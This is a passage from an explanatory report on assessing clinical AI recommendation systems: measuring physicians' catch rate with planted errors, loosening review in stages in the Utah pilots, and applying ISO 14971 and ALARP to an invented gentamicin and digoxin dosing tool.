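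Planted errors resolve much of this ambiguity if the hospital decides beforehand what result would make it act. Suppose the catch rate was 90 per cent in the original test and the hospital plants 30 errors each quarter. It should expect three misses a quarter. If it investigates whenever there are seven or more misses, it will raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of quarters. If the true catch rate has fallen to 70 per cent, it has about an 84 per cent chance of noticing the drop in any given quarter.

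To monitor physicians' skill, the hospital can switch off the recommendations for a small, randomly chosen share of low-risk cases and compare the results from year to year. It could also test physicians on invented high-risk cases. Choosing the real cases at random avoids some of the doubts about the Polish study, because physicians can't choose which patients they treat without the recommendations.

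A new version of the system can make different errors, which reviewers may be worse at catching. The contract should require the vendor to announce every change, including changes to settings. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians judged 31 per cent of its refusals overly cautious. Such a change needs no new model, but the system then approves borderline cases that the earlier results did not cover. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on the same cases and have specialists review those where the versions disagree.

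### Loosening review in stages

If monitoring shows good results, an organisation may want to review less. Another pilot in Utah reduces review on a fixed schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It chooses among preapproved topical treatments, using photographs of the patient's face and answers to health questions, and doesn't treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. The system then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives the second stage 500 patients of its own, which would bring the total for the first two stages to 600.) The pilot ends on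 5 October 2027.

If the physicians find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after the first 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500, by the 3/*n* approximation. A system that makes a serious error in one patient out of 200 would make none in the first 100 about 61 per cent of the time (0.995<sup>100</sup>).

These limits assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the limit rises to

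3/(*n* × *c*).

If physicians catch half of the system's errors, a record with no errors caught is compatible with an error rate of up to 6 per cent after 100 patients and 1.2 per cent after 500. An inattentive physician approves nearly everything, and so produces a clean record that seems to justify less review. Inattention could also help explain Nolla's own figure, that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. Planting a few dozen errors in the first stage would show what share physicians catch, which is needed to interpret a clean record.

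Other pilots in the state have stricter review requirements. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review Doctronic's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, physicians review its first 250 renewals and must agree with more than 98 per cent before review is loosened. That allows at most four disagreements. But the threshold ignores how serious each disagreement is, so the system could pass even if all four involved dangerous renewals.

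The third stage of the acne pilot can detect problems only slowly. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and one prescription in 200 contains a serious error. Each weekly sample then has about a 10 per cent chance of including an error, so finding the first one would take around ten weeks on average. By then about ten patients would have received one of these prescriptions. The EDPS also objects that sampling may find errors only after they have caused harm, and recommends checking a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. For Nolla, these might be patients whose photographs are hard for the system to classify, because their rash may not be acne.

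Utah's schedule is defensible as a cautious experiment for mild acne and creams, since most mistakes would do little harm. The state's agreement with Nolla also avoids one of Green's concerns, because the company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability to its patients for harm from the system's output (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

The same schedule would be far too weak for the hospital's antibiotic system. With review, that system causes about one serious reaction per 10,000 recommendations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that less review keeps the rate at or below that level, the hospital would need about 30,000 recommendations without a serious reaction, but even at that rate, about three would be expected. The hospital would do better to loosen review only for types of recommendation that can't cause severe harm, and to return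 to full review whenever the catch rate for planted errors falls below the limit or the vendor changes the model.

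## Estimating the remaining risk: a worked assessment

A hospital that has measured its reviewers' catch rate still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers of medical devices make this decision using a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971. The standard is written for manufacturers, but others who work with a device can use the same process, and a hospital can adopt it with few changes.

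### The process of ISO 14971

Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for ISO 14971, describes six steps in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

1. Plan the work, and set the criteria for acceptable risk.
2. Assess the risks. The team describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards and the events that could turn each one into harm, estimates each risk, and compares it with the criteria.
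3. Control the risks that fail the criteria. The team chooses safeguards, verifies that they are in place and that they work, and checks that they create no new risks.
4. Evaluate the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one.
5. Review whether the team carried out the plan before anyone uses the device on patients.
6. Collect information once the device is in use, and reopen the assessment when necessary.

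To estimate a risk in the second step, the team can split the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. For a dosing tool, P1 is the chance that a patient gets a wrong dose, and P2 is the chance that the dose injures the patient. A reviewer can lower P1 but usually has no effect on P2.

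ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the standard correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same device.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion for devices that use machine learning. It adds no new process. In the final draft, ISO recommends that developers set the device's performance criteria at the start, since test results could otherwise influence what they accept. It also recommends a team that includes people who know the clinical workflow and people trained in how users interact with devices.

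NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reviews the published version and praises its table of hazards, which includes "overtrust". The maker now also has to state in the device's plan when it will retrain the model and when it will go back to an earlier version. But NSF finds that the document lists many risks and rarely explains how to measure them. Anyone who wants a number for the effect of specialist review has to work it out independently.

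The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF objects that these models fit the specification's definition of machine learning, and that some devices use a language model only to sort cases into categories. An assessor of a system that uses a language model to give recommendations can still apply ISO 14971 and borrow from the hazard table, but can't cite the specification as covering the system.

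### Where review belongs among the safeguards

EU law ranks safeguards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which governs medical devices, manufacturers must apply them in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protective measures, such as alarms, against risks that remain.
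3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's rule on risk management, sets the same order for high-risk AI systems. Putting safe design before warnings makes sense because the design still works when nobody reads the warning or acts on it.

Neither text lists review by a specialist. If all the vendor has done is write "a physician must verify every dose" in the manual, review belongs in the third group, with the other instructions. It comes closer to a protective measure if the software withholds the order until the physician has entered the patient's weight from a fresh measurement. A vendor might call review a protective measure even without such a check, because the physician stands between the wrong dose and the patient. van Vroonhoven counts alarms as protective measures, and they too depend on somebody responding.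 But an alarm alerts the physician when to act, whereas a wrong recommendation usually looks just like a right one. Whichever group review belongs in, the standard requires verification that safeguards work, so somebody has to measure the catch rate.

The assessor should estimate the risk both with and without the physician's review, because the physician is not part of the device and the vendor controls neither the physician's time nor the ward's staffing. Van Vroonhoven discourages teams from estimating the risk without a safeguard that is always part of the device's design. This advice is reasonable for cable insulation but could mislead an assessor who applies it to a physician's review.

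The hospital can't leave this to the vendor, because Article 9 limits the vendor's duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A shortage of physicians to check the doses on a ward falls outside that duty, so the hospital has to address it.

### An invented dosing tool

The rest of the assessment uses an invented tool that recommends daily doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic, and digoxin, a heart drug. All figures about the tool, its users and its costs are also invented. Both drugs are dangerous in overdose and build up in patients whose kidneys work poorly. The tool uses machine learning but no language model, so ISO/TS 24971-2 covers it.

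The users are hospital physicians who have examined the patient and have at least three minutes for the decision. The patients are adults on ordinary wards. The tool uses age, weight, blood tests and the coded list of current drugs, but not notes or letters. The hospital excludes children, pregnant women, patients on dialysis, and any use without a physician's signature. The software can enforce most of these exclusions by not displaying a dose.

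The next step is to list hazards. For the human side, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by medical device regulators, names over-reliance, under-reliance, "verification fatigue" and the loss of clinical knowledge. It warns that such risks may develop over time and escape early tests. Part of the hospital's list might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible result | Safeguard to consider first |
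|---|---|---|
| The record contains an old weight | Overdose of gentamicin | Design: take the weight directly from the ward's scale |
| Kidney function falls after the physician has signed, and the tool gives no prompt | The drug builds up | Design: recalculate after every blood test |
| The patient takes a drug from home that raises digoxin levels, and the coded list omits it | Dangerous heart rhythm | Protective measure: withhold the dose until a pharmacist confirms the list |
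| After weeks of correct advice, the physician approves a large overdose | Poisoning | Protective measure: a maximum dose that the software can't exceed |
| The physician distrusts the tool and replaces a right dose | Too much or too little of the drug | Information: show the inputs and the calculation |

The kidney hazard leads to an omission error, since the dose was right when the physician signed it.

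Defining a few dangerous situations in advance also lets evaluators compare the tool with physicians. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* counted unsafe decisions by the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and by human clinicians in four hazardous scenarios. The AI Clinician made fewer in three scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. This evidence is useful, but it covers only the system on its own.

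### Three estimates and a break-even point

Suppose the dosing tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 400 are wrong and 9,600 are right. Physicians replace 0.2 per cent of the right ones, about 19, with a wrong dose. Without the tool, the same physicians would make 200 wrong decisions for these patients.

The hospital hasn't yet measured how often physicians miss the tool's errors, so the assessor tries three rates. These are calculated with the nuclear industry's formulas for zero, moderate and high dependence, assuming a reviewer would miss 5 per cent of errors if the tool had no influence.

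| Wrong advice that physicians miss | Wrong decisions after wrong advice | Wrong decisions after right advice | Total | Compared with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 161 fewer |
| 18.6% | 74 | 19 | 93 | 107 fewer |
| 52.5% | 210 | 19 | 229 | 29 more |

The tool helps at the two lower rates but not at the highest. At 52.5 per cent, physicians make 210 wrong decisions just in the cases where the advice is wrong, which is more than they would make on all 10,000 patients without the tool. The advice must therefore cause at least ten of those errors.

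The hospital would then do better without the tool, but an assessor who compares the reviewed tool only with the unreviewed one would miss this. Review still looks effective in that comparison, which is the one the usual argument makes, because 400 patients would get a wrong dose if the tool acted alone and physicians reduce that number by 43 per cent.

The break-even catch rate is the rate at which the hospital makes as many errors with the tool as without it. Let *W* be the number of wrong recommendations, *F* the number of right ones that physicians replace with a wrong dose, and *B* the number of errors without the tool. The two totals are equal when *W*(1 − *c*) + *F* = *B*, so the break-even rate is

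*c** = 1 − (*B* − *F*)/*W*.

Here it is 1 − 181/400, or about 55 per cent. This gives the hospital a target before it runs any test. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, so the hospital can't assume that its own specialists will reach 55 per cent.

Omissions raise the break-even rate. Suppose kidney function falls after the first dose in 300 patients a year. Without the tool, physicians fail to adjust the dose for 30 of them. With it, they wait for a prompt that the tool doesn't give, and fail to adjust the dose for 60. The extra 30 errors add to every total in the table and raise the break-even rate to about 62 per cent. If the tool recalculated after every blood test, it might instead prevent some of the original 30 errors. The estimates below exclude these omissions.

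### When the tool's errors are worse

So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of the physicians' own errors are severe (they could kill the patient), compared with 10 per cent of the tool's. Physicians rarely order ten times the right dose of a drug they know well, but a tool may recommend that whenever somebody has mistyped the patient's weight. Suppose also that physicians miss severe and minor errors equally often, and that each severe error counts as 100 minor ones.

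| | Wrong decisions | Severe ones | Harm in units of one minor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 200 | 4.0 | 596 |
| Physicians miss 5% | 39 | 2.4 | 275 |
| Physicians miss 18.6% | 93 | 7.8 | 867 |
| Physicians miss 52.5% | 229 | 21.4 | 2,346 |

When physicians miss 18.6 per cent of wrong advice, the tool more than halves the number of errors but increases the harm by 45 per cent. This reverses the conclusion, although the tool and the physicians have not changed.

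If the tool's errors are on average *k* times as harmful as the physicians' own, the break-even rate becomes

*c** = 1 − (*B* − *F*)/(*k* × *W*).

In this example *k* is about 3.7, and the break-even rate rises from 55 to 88 per cent.

The weight of 100 is a value judgement, and the assessor should say so openly. Reporting the weight at which the verdict changes is more useful. If physicians miss 18.6 per cent, the tool does more harm than good once a severe error counts for more than about 29 minor ones. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 29.

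### Which measurement to make first

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to show how far the result moves. This one starts from a miss rate of 18.6 per cent, with 10 per cent of the tool's errors severe. The tool adds 271 units of harm a year on those figures.

| Input | Range | Change in harm compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that physicians miss | 5% to 52.5% | −321 to +1,750 |
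| Share of the tool's errors that are severe | 2% to 20% | −317 to +1,006 |
| Right advice that physicians replace with a wrong dose | 0.1% to 1% | +242 to +500 |
| Wrong recommendations a year | 300 to 500 | +69 to +473 |
| Wrong decisions a year without the tool | 250 to 150 | +122 to +420 |

Only the miss rate and the share of severe errors can change the verdict alone. The ranges are invented too, and a real assessor should take them from data or from the disagreement among experts. Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that change the verdict. For example, the tool would reduce harm slightly if there were 300 wrong recommendations and 250 errors without the tool, although neither change is enough by itself.

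The hospital would learn most from measuring how often physicians stop the tool's severe errors. There are 40 of these a year, and at 100 units each they make up most of the total. For the tool to break even, physicians have to stop about 88 per cent of them. That figure depends little on how they handle the 360 minor errors, rising only from 87 per cent if they miss 5 per cent of those to 91 per cent if they miss 52.5 per cent. A general test with mostly minor errors would therefore be a poor measure of how often physicians stop severe ones.

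*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an intensive care simulation that offers a model for such a test. Physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and the patient data, and a nurse then asked them what to prescribe for the next hour. The study used both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Its designers first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with the safe or unsafe ratings 93 per cent of the time. A hospital can also check its planted errors with other doctors before running the test.

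Suppose the hospital plants 200 severe dosing errors and physicians stop 188. The Wilson interval then runs from 90 to 97 per cent, above the required 88 per cent. If they stop 184, the interval starts at 87 per cent, and the hospital can't yet rule out that the tool does more harm than good.

The hospital also needs to know how many severe errors the tool makes. In a three-month silent trial, it would expect to find about ten. If it found ten, the true yearly number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70, and at 70 the physicians would have to stop about 93 per cent of them. The hospital should therefore extend the silent trial beyond three months, or run the tool on old records from the same wards as well. Old records can show where the tool goes wrong but not how patients would have fared on its advice. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General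 Anesthesia Management*, which compared AI advice with anaesthetists' decisions retrospectively, acknowledges that it could not assess the effect of the advice on patients.

### How much risk is acceptable?

One possible criterion is a fixed limit, such as no more than five severe errors per 10,000 recommendations. A limit is easy to check, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. The dosing tool would pass if physicians miss 5 per cent of its wrong advice, but fail at the two higher miss rates. However, a fixed limit doesn't account for how many severe errors occur without the tool. The hospital's own physicians would exceed a limit of three, because they make four severe errors when working without the tool.

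Comparing the tool with the baseline avoids that problem, because patients need treatment either way. But a hospital with careless prescribing can use this comparison to justify a poor tool. The hospital might also have got a bigger improvement for less money by putting another pharmacist on the ward.

British safety law uses a different test, under which an organisation must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a 1949 judgment in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The organisation may refuse a safeguard only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

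HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, shows how to apply the test. It divides risks into three regions. An organisation must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost, while for a broadly acceptable one it is usually enough to follow good practice. For a risk between these two, the organisation has to explain what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. To judge disproportion, HSE divides the cost of a safeguard by the value of the harm it prevents. The ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate starts at 1 and rises with the risk. The guidance mentions a suggested upper value of 10 but doesn't specify how the ratio should rise from 1 to 10.

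The hospital could compare two safeguards in this way, judging each against the tool with a miss rate of 18.6 per cent. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* recommends using the same baseline for all options. We assume that one severe error in 100 kills the patient, and we value preventing a death at about £1.65 million, HSE's 2008 figure.

| Safeguard | Severe errors prevented a year | Value of deaths prevented | Yearly cost | Cost divided by value |
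|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose in the software | 1.9 | £31,000 | £5,000 | 0.2 |
| Second physician who works out every dose without seeing the advice | 3.7 | £61,000 | £200,000 | 3.3 |

The hospital clearly has to install the maximum-dose limit. It also has to pay for the second physician if the risk is close to intolerable, but not if the risk is already nearly acceptable. The values count only deaths, so including injuries would strengthen the case for both measures.

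European regulators have resisted bringing costs into the decision. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the European Commission objected in 2010 to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs. Manufacturers had to reduce risks "as far as possible", without economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The 2017 regulation on medical devices now defines "as far as possible" as the point beyond which further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, if the tool gave no dose for anyone with weak kidneys, this would prevent many of its errors, but the patients whose doses are hardest to calculate would lose its help. In the final AI Act, Article 9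 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost.

The strict rule is attractive because a company allowed to weigh costs has a motive to exaggerate them. But a company could always add another safeguard, so even under the strict rule it has to decide where to stop. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that an open judgement about what is reasonable deserves more trust than a hidden one. They are right, provided the people who bear the risk can see the calculation and influence it.

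Patients bear the risk of the dosing tool, while the hospital saves physicians' time and the vendor gets paid. The risk is also uneven among patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations concern people with weak kidneys, and half of the tool's 400 errors fall on them. At a miss rate of 18.6 per cent, wrong decisions for the other patients drop from 170 to about 55, but those for people with weak kidneys rise from 30 to about 39. The overall figures don't show that the tool would make most patients safer while putting the most vulnerable at greater risk.

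A defensible policy uses all three criteria. The hospital first sets a ceiling on severe errors, then requires that no identifiable group of patients does worse than without the tool, and finally adds every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Patients should help to set the ceiling and the weight of a severe error, because they would be exposed to the risk, while physicians and managers would not. ISO also acknowledges that people judge a risk differently if it seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group.

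### The record

The standard calls for a risk management file in which a reader can trace every hazard to its analysis, its safeguards and the risk that remains. For the dosing tool, the most important page might contain these claims, with invented results:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reassess if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool makes about 40 severe errors a year | Silent trial and old records, graded by two specialists | Next year's patients resemble last year's | The vendor changes the model, or another ward starts using it |
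| Physicians stop at least 88% of severe errors | 188 of 200 planted errors | The planted errors resemble the tool's own, and physicians have three minutes | The catch rate in a quarterly test falls below the limit |
| Physicians replace 0.2% of right doses with wrong ones | Specialists' review of a sample of overrides | The sample is representative | Overrides rise sharply |
| Physicians alone make 200 errors, four of them severe | Review of a year's prescriptions before the tool | The review found nearly all errors | Staffing or guidelines change |
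| A severe error counts as 100 minor ones | Decision by a panel of patients and staff | The panel speaks for those at risk | The panel's yearly meeting changes it |

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence, because a later reader can check a test result but may not notice an unstated assumption. Each claim also needs an owner and a date, and the file should name the exact versions of the software and its test data.

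van Vroonhoven lists four findings that should reopen an assessment: a hazard nobody had identified, a risk that is no longer acceptable, a benefit that no longer outweighs the risk, and a change in the state of the art. The last can make a tool unacceptable even if it works exactly as it did on the first day. If a competitor's tool makes ten severe errors a year instead of 40, the hospital has to explain why it is keeping the old one.

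The file should also include a plan for what happens when a limit is crossed. For the dosing tool, the pharmacy could switch off recommendations for both drugs the same day and return to its previous procedure. That is possible only if the physicians can still calculate the doses themselves, so the hospital has to test whether they can as well.
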